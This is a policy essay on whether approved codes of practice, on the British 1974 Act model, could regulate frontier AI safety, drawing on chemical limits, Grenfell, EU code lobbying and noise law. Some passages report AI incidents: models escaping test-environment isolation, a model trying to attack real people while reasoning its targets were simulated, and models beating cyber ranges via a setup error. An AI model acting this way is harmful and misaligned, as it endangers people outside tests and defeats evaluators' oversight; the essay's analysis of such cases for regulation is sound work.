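### Do a dozen expert companies need a code?

Approved codes usually serve large numbers of firms, and Löfstedt found that small firms without specialists gained the most from them. Frontier AI has only about a dozen main developers, all with plenty of specialists. Ayobami acknowledges that these developers are better placed than regulators to evaluate their own models, so a code could give experts advice from people who know less than they do. With so few companies, a regulator could also deal with each one individually.

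This is a strong argument against a code that tries to teach developers how to design safeguards, but a much weaker one against a code that requires a few basic checks. Anthropic had the expertise to check an internet connection, but it later admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. A binding requirement to check the connection might have prevented the incidents.

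By the reasoning in *Davies*, developers' expertise is also a reason to make them justify any departure from the code. If legislators extended the duty to the contractors and other partners that test models for developers, a code on testing would apply to more than a dozen companies.

British law allows for approved codes even in fields with complex hazards, where companies often have their own specialists. Annotations to the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* show that its provisions on approved codes also apply to later regulations on offshore safety cases, major accident hazards and the contained use of genetically modified organisms. The annotations do not show how often HSE has used codes in these fields or how well they have worked.

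### Safety cases and licences

The offshore rules are especially relevant because they combine approved codes with safety cases. The company responsible for an installation prepares the safety case, and HSE can approve a code on how to meet duties under the same regulations.

A frontier developer could use both in a similar way. Before a series of cyber tests, its safety case would explain why the whole programme was acceptably safe. The developer could rely on the approved clause and its record of the check for network isolation. If the new model was much better at hacking than the last one, the developer would need its own evidence that the environment could still contain the new model. This would partly answer the objection about expert companies, since the code would cover only the routine checks and leave developers to make the harder arguments themselves.

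Safety cases have problems of their own. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal use of safety cases in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965. They argue that AI researchers use the name without following enough of the method. Frontier safety cases tend to focus on whether tests find anything wrong with a finished model, but an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one part of that process. A badly done safety case can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision somebody has already made.

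Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal to turn safety case arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case has to suit a particular system and change with it. An approved code is less rigid, but its reverse burden of proof would still favour the approved text. Approving individual checks that many safety cases could use would therefore be safer than approving a model argument for developers to copy.

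A licence would give the regulator more control, because a developer would need permission before it could act. This suits actions that could cause irreversible harm, such as publicly releasing the weights of a dangerous model. The 1974 Act already allows regulations to make requirements depend on HSE's approval. But the regulator would have to judge every model that needed a licence, and a mistake could delay a safe model or give false confidence in a dangerous one.

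A licence required only for releasing a model would not cover tests on models that developers never planned to release. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents was an internal research model. A licence for testing could make verified isolation a condition, so that the regulator could stop the tests after a missed check without going to court. But unless the condition allowed alternatives, the developer would lose its freedom under section 17 to protect people in another way.

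## Would AI developers control the content of the code?

AI developers would influence any code on frontier safety, because they hold most of the evidence about how their models behave. Some of that influence would make the code more accurate. Influence becomes regulatory capture when it steers the rules towards the industry's interests and away from the public's. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all of these conditions.

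An industry can shape a code by supplying or withholding facts, paying for more participants than anyone else can, building ties with decision-makers, or pushing for rules that new rivals cannot afford to meet. The best evidence comes from rules on workplace chemicals and building fires, where people have had decades to study the results.

### Who supplied the evidence for chemical limits?

Since the 1940s, a committee of the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists has published limits for chemicals in workplace air. Despite its name, the conference is a voluntary body with no formal ties to the US government. Many countries adopted its limits, and the United States turned almost the whole 1968 list into law.

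Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, read the committee's published reasons for every chemical on its 1986 list, just under 600. They judged that unpublished information from companies had been important in setting the limits for 104 chemicals, and for 15 of those the committee cited nothing else. They could find written copies of far less than half of this information, partly because some of it had reached the committee by telephone. They accepted that other experts would have chosen a slightly different set of chemicals from the 104.

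The committee's minutes from 1972 to 1976 show that it gave Dow and DuPont employees the main responsibility for reviewing their own companies' major products. Hervey Elkins, a long-serving member, complained in 1975 that industry representatives often recommended limits far above the levels at which their own plants took action.

The history of the arsenic limit is hard to defend, although relying on company data does not prove that a limit was wrong. In 1948, researchers published strong evidence of lung and skin cancer among workers at a factory that made arsenic sheep dip. That year the committee raised its limit from 100 to 500 micrograms per cubic metre without giving a reason. It later supported the higher figure with a confidential report from a smelting company's medical director. When the director published the work, government scientists concluded that it showed more deaths from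 lung cancer, the opposite of his own conclusion. In 1978 the American workplace regulator set a legal limit of 10 micrograms.

*But They Are Not Thresholds* (Roach and Rappaport, 1990) tested the limits more directly, using 158 pairs of figures on exposure and harm from the human studies cited in the committee's 1976 documentation. Most of the studies with exposures at or below the limit showed ill effects. The limits followed the exposure levels in the studies much more closely than the harm, which suggests that the committee had largely set them at what industry could already achieve.

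Companies also affected the limits by not sharing data. In 1969 the committee's chairman, Herbert Stokinger, called the chemical industry's contribution of data on new substances "pathetic". Firms shared more when a change threatened them. After the committee gave notice of planned changes in 1964, they sent data that led to 9 of that year's 23 additions. Excluding industry would therefore have left the committee with even less data.

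An AI regulator would start with a similar problem, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about its research. Stokinger's committee had no means of studying Dow's workers itself, but a regulator with access to a model can run its own tests, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. Tests would help less in establishing facts about a company's internal practices, so a legal power to demand records matters most there.

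### Grenfell Tower and the fire guidance

The June 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people, spread up the outside of the building through cladding panels with a plastic core. The official guidance on fire safety in buildings, Approved Document B, has about the same legal weight as the Highway Code. Failing to follow it tends to show a breach of the Building Regulations, and following it tends to show compliance.

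The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report (2024) found that the guidance on external walls was inadequate and that the responsible government department had missed repeated chances to correct it. In 2001, panels with a core similar to that of Grenfell's burned violently in a large test carried out for the department, which neither published the result nor tightened the guidance. In 2013, after a fire at another London block had killed six people, a coroner asked for a review of the guidance, but the department had not finished the review when Grenfell burned.

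The department relied for technical advice on the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a government laboratory until it was privatised in 1997. BRE also sold fire tests to the manufacturers whose products the guidance covered. The inquiry found that poor practice and a lack of scientific rigour had left BRE open to manipulation. In 2014, for example, the insulation maker Celotex passed a test on a wall with fire-resistant boards added in critical places. The test report did not mention the boards, and the inquiry found that BRE had been complicit. The inquiry also criticised the National House Building Council, which competed for work as a building inspector, for being unwilling to upset its customers by revealing how widely they used combustible insulation.

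Capture explains only part of this. The inquiry also blamed the government's enthusiasm for deregulation, which dominated the department's thinking so much that the department delayed or ignored matters affecting people's safety. Manufacturers corrupted the tests, but officials had enough warning to improve the guidance without the manufacturers' help.

The findings about BRE are the most relevant to AI because many clauses in a frontier code would refer to test results. If developers choose and pay the testers, even a strict clause could produce weak evidence. An approving body could reduce that risk by assigning testers itself and charging developers a fee. It would also need the full test record, including any changes made to the model or its safeguards before or during the test.

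### Money, numbers and research

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million to influence EU technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. That pays for a lot of staff time, but the amount does not show how much influence they gained.

Companies do not dominate every channel either. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited and checked the method against comments they had labelled by hand. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that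 industry captures regulators through public comments alone.

This is reassuring about open consultation, but it does not cover private meetings or unpublished data. Counting citations also cannot show which comments changed a rule. Tran and colleagues note that earlier research on American rulemaking found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules.

Companies can also influence the research that others cite. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises an earlier paper by Bommasani and colleagues that called for AI policy based on evidence. It says that five of the earlier paper's seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta, had commercial affiliations that the paper did not disclose.

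Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen described companies influencing which issues reach the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, 10 mentioned influence over academics and 9 mentioned control of information. The interviews help identify routes of influence, but they record what experts believed and cannot measure how often any route worked.

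### Who had access to the EU code?

The fullest account of industry influence on an AI code is *Coded for Privileged Access*, which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published with LobbyControl while the EU code was still in draft. It draws on leaked lobbying papers and interviews, some of them anonymous.

The companies that build general-purpose models had their own workshops with the experts drafting the code. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the organisations on the reported list. About 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops and, according to sources, never received the minutes. In the meetings open to them, they submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten with the most votes. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, the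 organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

A Commission spokesman rejected the criticism, denying any "structural favouring" and saying that everyone could contribute equally, by the same routes (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with workshops for developers only. A better defence would have been that developers had to carry out the measures and could explain which ones were practical. Google, however, complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered developers.

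Access may have narrowed again. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025) that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as drafting neared its end.

The consultants who supported the drafting also had ties to developers. Wavestone, the lead contractor, helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI tools and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the two campaign groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. The consultants did not write the code, but according to insiders they organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written submissions, which could still affect what the drafters noticed. A professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

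### What changed between the drafts?

The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for this assessment to become optional, and the third draft moved the risk to a list for potential consideration. The copyright chapter's duty to check third-party datasets was also softened to a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information about them.

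The companies did not get everything they wanted. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the code, compared the final version with developers' own frameworks. He found that no company's framework at the time dealt comprehensively with all four risks the code covers. Meta's left out loss of control, and Anthropic's left out manipulation. The code also required developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, whereas most had only compared test results with capability thresholds. However, developers still decide how much risk is acceptable.

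Lobbying therefore seems to have had more effect on the provisions on discrimination and copyright than on the chapter that most resembles a frontier safety code. One of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources similarly said that companies had resisted outside testing but fought much harder over copyright. The sequence of drafts cannot prove that lobbying caused any particular change, and the chairs are still bound by their promise of confidentiality.

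### Personal ties and rules against rivals

The committee on chemical limits shows how personal ties can matter. Dr Paul Gross did confidential research for the asbestos manufacturer Manville in the 1960s while chairing the committee's group on insoluble dusts. In 1969, as a member of a separate government committee, he secretly gave three asbestos companies a draft report. The chemical limits committee kept the same asbestos limit from 1946 to 1970. By 1964 it was evident that nearly half of insulation workers with average exposures around that limit were dying of asbestosis or cancer caused by their work.

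For AI there are allegations but little systematic evidence. Campaigners have objected to the Commission's choice of an AI envoy who sits on company boards and, they say, owns millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies and other firms. The Ombudsman has opened an inquiry, according to Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*. A new approving body would probably have to recruit from the few companies that build frontier models, and some of its staff would expect to return to them. Making officials wait before they join a developer would help, but would also make it harder to hire people with the right skills.

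There is less evidence that developers want strict rules to keep out competitors. In Brussels, Google, Microsoft and Meta asked for fewer requirements. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that large technology firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly about missing, weak or lopsided regulation. A code could still accidentally favour established companies if it specified a method only one of them owned, such as Anthropic's classifiers. It could avoid this by stating the result a safeguard must achieve. California's $500 million revenue threshold is another solution because it exempts small rivals from the main duties, but a small company could also build a dangerous model.

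### Telling useful advice from pressure

When industry asks for a weaker rule, an approving body can check whether the request rests on a fact that outsiders can verify. For example, laboratories could test the lead industry's objections to HSE's first blood-lead levels for women, because those objections concerned background lead and the limits of measurement. But the arsenic limit rested on a report that outsiders could not see, and that was later found to support the opposite conclusion.

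The European changes are harder to classify. Google and Microsoft argued that parts of the draft went beyond the AI Act. If they were right, narrowing the code corrected a legal error. They also complained that the copyright checks would make them prove compliance. That is a dispute about who should bear the burden of proof, which no measurement could settle. Drafters can reasonably accept such an argument, but they should explain why.

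A regulator can also reject a document that industry prefers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) reports that large technology companies were promoting international standards in place of ones written for the AI Act. The European Commission examined one of these, ISO/IEC 42001, and found it unsuitable for meeting the Act's quality management rules for high-risk AI systems, because its idea of risk and its overall purpose differed from the Act's. The Commission had its own technical staff and a legal text to compare the standard with, and an approving body for frontier AI would need both.

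### Do seats for workers and the public help?

One of the Robens committee's seven members was a trade unionist. But the historian Chris Sirrs, whom Ashton quotes, found the committee more sympathetic to the proposals of the Confederation of British Industry, the main employers' body, except on consultation between managers and workers. The committee quickly dismissed the Trades Union Congress's view that Britain needed more inspectors and higher fines. Employers' lobbying may not have been decisive, because the committee's sponsoring department already wanted what they proposed. Union leaders disliked parts of the report but urged the government to act on it.

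The 1974 Act gave unions a more lasting role by requiring ministers to consult workers' organisations, as well as employers', about some appointments to HSE's board. It is less obvious who should represent the people at risk from frontier AI. Hospitals, security specialists and companies that host other people's data would be sensible choices, because they would have to deal with a cyberattack or an outbreak and know things about defending against one that developers may not.

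Counts of who sits on a committee can mislead. Corporate Europe Observatory calculated that only 9 per cent of the members of the European committee writing standards for high-risk AI came from civil society. The European Commission cites a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half. Both figures could be right, since the second covers far more kinds of people. But the committee's membership list does not give professional affiliations, so outsiders cannot check whether an "independent" expert consults for a technology company. The Ombudsman closed a complaint about the process in November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to a notice published with the European Commission's reply.

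Seats are also of little use to organisations that cannot afford to staff them. EU grants for standards work average €1.37 million a year for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for the trade union confederation, while a small business body has received €1.65 million. These grants cover every industry, not only AI. They have had some effect, since ANEC has experts in all the AI committee's working groups and the small business body chairs an important one, but ECOS seems mostly to observe. Specialists in frontier AI would be expensive, so a levy on developers might be a better source of money, provided that an independent body distributed it.

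### Chairs, conflicts and published submissions

Independent chairs were probably the EU code's strongest protection against developer control, since they could adopt rules that developers opposed. But the code was voluntary, so developers could push back by refusing to sign it. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without developers' signatures the code would be "a joke". A British-style code would remove much of that leverage because it would not depend on their signatures. Developers could still threaten to keep their models out of the country, and that threat would be stronger in Britain than in the United States.

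Rules on conflicts of interest need to cover particular decisions as well as appointments. A rule against leading the review of an employer's product would have stopped Dow's staff from doing so, but the committee could still have questioned them as witnesses. Because there are only about a dozen frontier developers, the same rule should cover direct competitors, who might want a clause that suits their own methods.

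Publishing submissions takes little effort and makes other checks possible. Tran and colleagues could study American comments because agencies post most of them online, though they had to use freedom of information law to get 146. The matching requests from Google and Microsoft, by contrast, became public through leaked papers. An approving body could publish who asked for each change, what evidence they gave and why the body agreed, while withholding details that would help an attacker.

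### Could a court correct a weak code?

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommended that each section of the fire guidance warn readers that following it does not necessarily satisfy the law. It also recommended that the bodies advising on the guidance include academics and people who have not served on similar bodies before.

Such a warning has force only if a court can find that the duty required more than the code. Section 17 leaves a British court free to do so, and the European Commission can reach the same conclusion about a company that follows the EU code. Deemed compliance would remove that freedom just when industry had most reason to weaken the text. Castleman and Ziem noted that manufacturers sued over toxic products readily argued that exposures within the published limit were considered safe. If the limit had been a complete defence, the companies that helped set it could have protected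 themselves from those claims.

Courts are a limited remedy for a weak code, though. A prosecutor would have to prove, without help from section 17's presumption, that the duty required more than the code did. That would take expert witnesses who understood frontier models and did not depend on developers for their income. Public funding for outside experts would therefore help in court as well as during drafting.

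## Would approval fix AI safety standards too early?

A code that is sound when experts write it can do harm later if nobody updates it. Approval might give today's AI safety methods legal weight shortly before researchers discover that they don't work. Workplace law has had this problem with limits on noise and chemicals.

### The 90-decibel limit

In 1972 Britain's Department of Employment published a code of practice on noise at work. It set a limit of 90 decibels for workers exposed to steady noise for eight hours a day. Employers who could not reduce the noise to that limit were to provide ear protectors.

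In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court considered harm from noise below the 90-decibel limit. Mrs Baker started work at a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, aged 15, and for 18 years the noise around her was about 85 decibels. Because the scale is logarithmic, that is roughly a third of the sound energy at 90. She lost a little of her hearing, and the noise played a small part in her tinnitus.

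The code included a warning that its limits were not "guaranteed to remove all risk", because some people are more susceptible than others. Officials had several chances to lower the 90-decibel limit. In 1975 an advisory sub-committee called it the most practicable standard but wanted a lower limit reconsidered regularly. In 1976 a British Standard gave employers a way to estimate how many workers a given noise level would harm. HSE drafted regulations and an approved code in 1981 that kept the limit at 90, but the regulations never became law. Change came from a European directive of 1986. From 1 January 1990, British employers had to make ear protectors available at 85 decibels.

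The Supreme Court voted three to two to restore the trial judge's decision that average employers could rely on the code until the late 1980s. It also accepted that they needed two years to introduce new precautions, so they were not liable before 1990. Mrs Baker, whose injury the judge had valued at £5,000, received nothing. Lord Mance, in the majority, pointed out that the statistics showed no natural threshold. After 40 years of exposure, the extra share of 60-year-olds with hearing loss was about 5 per cent at 85 decibels and 4 per cent at 84.

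Lord Kerr dissented. He argued that employers who used the code as a defence also had to accept its warning, and a minister had said the code was "certainly not a blueprint for inaction". From 1976 employers could have estimated how many of their workers were at risk, and the trial judge had found that cost was never a good reason to withhold ear protectors. Lord Kerr was especially critical of an engineer who gave evidence for one of the employers and had advised clients on how to comply with the code, when they should have been asking how to avoid foreseeable harm.

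Lord Clarke, the other dissenter, observed that the science had hardly changed since 1970, but the amount of risk that industry and regulators were prepared to disregard had. A code can therefore become outdated without any new discovery.

The dissenters had the better argument about what employers could have known. But it would have been harsh to find an ordinary firm negligent for following a limit that HSE's own inspectors used. Woods wrote in *Case Comment* (2011) that the ruling effectively ended claims over exposure to noise of 85 to 90 decibels between 1978 and 1990.

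The noise code was ordinary official guidance, published two years before the 1974 Act created approved codes. A court hearing a similar claim would probably give an approved code at least as much weight, so approval could make an outdated limit harder to challenge.

### Chemical limits from 1971

Binding limits can last even longer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace regulator, adopted most of its limits for airborne chemicals on 29 May 1971, according to FACOSH's *Recommendations for Consideration by the U.S. Secretary of Labor* (2019). They came largely from the industrial hygienists' 1968 list. ISHN's *OSHA* (2015) reported that the regulator had never updated 95 per cent of the limits. According to EHS Today, the limit for toluene, a solvent, was 200 parts per million, twice what the government's research institute recommended.

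OSHA tried to catch up in 1989 by lowering 212 limits and adding 164 new ones in a single rule, as OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) explains. Industry and unions challenged the rule, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 1992. The court said OSHA had not shown in enough detail that each limit would remove a significant risk and was feasible in every industry that used the chemical. The old limits stayed in force, though OSHA now describes many of them as "outdated and inadequate" and recommends that employers consider stricter limits from other bodies.

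Adopting the limits was much easier than changing them. In 1971 OSHA had temporary powers to adopt existing standards wholesale, but by 1989 it had to justify each new limit separately. An AI law could repeat this mistake if it quickly gave developers' existing practices legal status and then required years of evidence to change them. Section 16 of the 1974 Act avoids part of the problem by using the same procedure to approve a code and to revise it.

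### Only tested practice

In November 1976 the House of Commons debated a new edition of the Highway Code. The transport minister, John Horam, said that because courts could take the code into account, it had to be kept up to date with reasonably frequent revisions and could contain only practices "developed and tested to the point where they are accepted as good practice" (Hansard 1976). That excluded new driving techniques and the latest experimental results.

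The government had not managed the first of these. The code dated from February 1969, and motorway traffic had more than doubled since then. Norman Fowler, speaking for the opposition, complained that the code did not mention temporary speed limits, and said motoring organisations wanted a faster procedure for changing it.

One new section did show how the two principles could work together. The Green Cross Code, a road-crossing procedure aimed mainly at children, began in 1971 as a separate publicity campaign. Researchers had studied how children behaved in traffic and which words they understood. The public had been using the procedure for about five years when the minister proposed adding it to the Highway Code.

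Five years would be a very long trial for an AI safety practice. A regulator cannot satisfy both of Horam's principles if a method takes longer to test than it stays useful. Whether AI safety methods have this problem depends on the practice, and developers' revisions give some indication of which practices are unstable.

### How often have developers rewritten their frameworks?

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced what happened to individual commitments in twelve revisions. Five of the developers have never issued a second version. The most prominent ones have all done so:

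| Developer | Versions | First and latest | Traced changes that weakened, removed or moved a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | September 2023, July 2026 | 103 of 117, in two revisions |
| OpenAI | 2 | December 2023, April 2025 | 30 of 32 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | May 2024, April 2026 | 23 of 39, in two revisions |
| xAI | 5, including two drafts | February 2025, June 2026 | 43 of 66 |
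| Meta | 2 | February 2025, April 2026 | 11 of 24 |
| Microsoft | 2 | February 2025, February 2026 | 9 of 13 |

The last column leaves out 173 new commitments, about a third of them in Meta's 2026 version. Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. These figures are approximate because an AI model made the first classification, Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, and nobody else coded the changes independently.

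Several companies dropped specific numbers from their safety standards. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress speeding up substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. It now compares progress with "historical rates". xAI dropped a rule that a model had to be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. Anthropic used to require a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better methods. It replaced that requirement with regular reports.

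Other changes affected what a company would do about a dangerous model. Anthropic had committed to pause when its safety measures fell behind, but in 2024 it replaced this with a commitment to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Meta had said it would not release a model at its "high" risk level, but now allows release if safeguards bring the risk down. OpenAI no longer promises to keep enabling outside research and government access, and leaves outside testing to its own discretion.

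Some revisions went the other way. Meta strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened, and so did Google DeepMind in its April 2026 revision.

This record could support either side. If companies replaced those numbers because the numbers were misleading, a regulator that had approved them in 2024 would have locked in bad rules. But Zhu counted changes without judging whether they were justified, and learning alone would not obviously push three-quarters of them in the same direction. For instance, a discovery about how to test a model would not be a reason to drop a promise of government access. The case against early approval is therefore stronger for measurements than for commitments about who may check them.

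### Can a code rely on AI tests?

Developers' if-then commitments usually rely on a capability evaluation to determine whether safeguards are needed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If an approved clause relied on an unreliable test, it could require safeguards for a harmless model or fail to require them for a dangerous one.

One source of doubt is that a model may think a test is not real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the July incident at the AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people outside the test by tampering with software they might use. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would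 harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat a model's bad behaviour as important evidence, even if a developer might dismiss it because the model was only acting in a simulation. A code could adopt this advice without naming a particular test, so the advice would be less likely to go out of date than a pass mark.

### From the easiest network to the hardest in eight months

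Tests also become less useful as models improve. The AI Security Institute measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended range. By the start of December, two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest range the institute had built, as Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026).

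The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the hardened network without help in every run they completed, although it had no deliberately planted way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The range can therefore no longer separate the best models from one another. The conditions favoured the models, since nobody was defending the network, their safeguards were off, and a setup error had given them extra access at the start, so the result does not prove that they could break into a well-defended company.

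HSE took more than eight months to open its public consultation on lead after its Board first discussed the proposals. If a regulator working at that pace had started drafting a clause around the small range in April, the test in the clause would have been easy by the time anyone could comment on it.

An easy test can still be useful for triggering stronger safeguards, which should then apply to every later model that passes. But using the same test to decide how strong those safeguards must be is a problem, because a model that barely passes would face the same requirements as one that is far more capable.

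Safeguards that depend on few people having access to a capability also become outdated quickly. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that a Chinese model with freely downloadable weights, released in October, performed about as well on three new cyber ranges as a closed American model from June. In July, the institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. A clause on controlling access to a closed model could therefore lose much of its purpose within a year, although there might still be other reasons for the controls.

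### Would the underlying duty fill the gap?

Supporters of approved codes can reply that, under section 17, a court could still convict a developer that followed an outdated code.

*Baker* weakens this reply. The employers had a statutory duty to keep the workplace safe so far as was reasonably practicable, and the majority judged what was "safe" by the general knowledge and standards of the time. The code was the best evidence of those standards. An outdated code can therefore lower both what employers do and what a court expects of them under the duty.

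The ruling made an exception for two large companies, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, which understood the risk below 90 decibels by early 1983. The UK Supreme Court confirmed that they could have been liable from 1985, five years before average employers. Courtaulds had opposed a lower European limit because of the cost. Frontier developers are more like these companies than like a small knitting firm, because they usually learn before anyone else that a safeguard has failed.

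Lord Mance would have rejected the exception. He thought it punished firms that had no new facts but took noise more seriously than their competitors did. A similar exception for AI might discourage developers from investigating risks. A statute could reduce that danger by requiring developers to investigate and barring them from relying on a clause they have good reason to believe no longer works. Without such a provision, a criminal court might treat the exception differently, because *Baker* was a civil case.

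Another reply is that a regulator can revise a code without new legislation. This is an advantage over the American chemical limits, but it helps only if the regulator uses it. HSE reconsidered the noise limit in 1981 and left it unchanged, and its lead code has gone more than twenty years without a new edition.

### Do rules about process last longer?

The noise code's procedure held up much better than its decibel limit. Under the code, employers were to measure the noise, reduce it at source if they could, and otherwise provide ear protectors. The regulations that replaced the code's standard in 1990 still relied on ear protectors, but made them available at a lower noise level. By 2005 employers had to provide them at 85 decibels, or at 80 if a worker asked.

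Some AI rules should last in the same way because they do not depend on how capable the model is. Examples include requirements to check a test environment's internet connection and record the result, and to log who has had access to model weights. But a threshold based on a score on a named hacking test might be out of date within the year.

Developers' revisions are a reason not to take this too far. Zhu found 86 material changes to commitments on governance, compared with 69 on thresholds and triggers and 34 on security. These are counts rather than rates, so governance may have the most changes only because frameworks contain more commitments on it. Still, the counts don't support the idea that companies leave process rules alone. Companies may also have changed these rules for convenience, which would be a reason to approve the rules.

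A process rule can last for years and achieve little. A check for open connections, for example, would not have found the flaw that OpenAI's models exploited.

### What waiting would cost

Britain was slow to regulate noise at work partly because an official committee found in 1963 that the problem was too poorly understood to justify legislation, although it considered voluntary action possible and essential. Woodworking and tractor cabs got their own rules earlier, but general regulations did not apply until 1990.

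The 1972 code was imperfect, but it gave inspectors an interim figure to enforce. Many people still worked above 90 decibels in the early 1980s, and inspectors concentrated on them because they faced the greatest risk. Waiting for a limit that protected everyone could have left those workers less protected, but it was a mistake to keep the interim figure for so long.

The same reasoning supports approving a few basic AI precautions now, such as checking a test environment's internet connection, which needs no advance in the science of testing. It does not support approving disputed thresholds, such as Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

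### Review dates and expiry

A fixed review date would at least make a regulator look at its code. Queensland's 2017 review proposed reviewing workplace codes every five years, and the EU's AI code sets a two-year review interval. Even two years would be too long for clauses based on AI tests, but a regulator could not realistically consult on an entire code every few months. It could review those clauses annually and the rules on records and access less often.

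Companies can also come to review their practices only as often as the law requires. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. Zhu found that it had changed this to at least every twelve months, saying it wanted to "align with regulatory obligations". An AI law should therefore require an earlier review after certain events, such as a serious incident or a new model passing a named test in every run. If the regulator then kept the clause, it should have to publish its reasons, which would make another decision like HSE's in 1981 easier to challenge.

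Automatic expiry is stricter, and who gains from it depends on the code's legal effect. Under deemed compliance, a developer loses its protection when a clause expires, so it has a reason to help the regulator write a new one. Under a rule like section 17, the prosecutor loses the presumption, so a developer that dislikes the clause has a reason to delay its replacement. Expiry therefore suits deemed compliance better. Under a rule like section 17, an expired clause could instead remain admissible as evidence but stop shifting the burden of proof.

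A regulator would also need to act quickly when it learned that a safeguard had failed. Section 16 has no emergency procedure, but an AI law could let the regulator suspend a clause at once for, say, six months while it consulted on a replacement. Developers would need some time to adapt, but the two years the court allowed for ear protectors would be longer than the useful life of many AI tests.

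When the regulator revises a code, it should list every change and state whether it makes the requirement stricter or weaker. Zhu found that readers could not fully identify 64 per cent of the changes to frameworks from the developers' own explanations. If a code has legal weight, a company that misses a change could end up breaking the law.

### Approving only the parts that are ready

Partial approval deals with the problem most directly. The regulator could approve checks on test environments and access to model weights, and keep thresholds and test scores in ordinary guidance, which it can change without the minister's consent. A new method could start as guidance, as the Green Cross Code did, and move into the approved code once several developers had used it and outside experts had tried to defeat it.

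The drawback is that the weakest kind of rule would cover some of the greatest dangers. Hacking ability is one example, because tests for it are changing fastest while the risk is growing.

A clause could cover part of this gap without fixing a score. It might say that if a model passes the hardest test available, the developer should assume it has the dangerous ability and apply the strongest relevant safeguards until a better test justifies relaxing them. OpenAI took a similar approach when, without waiting for confirmation, it acted on the possibility that Astra had reached its Critical threshold. The rule would stay the same as tests improved, but the regulator would have to keep an up-to-date list of acceptable tests so that a developer could not choose an easy one and call it the hardest.
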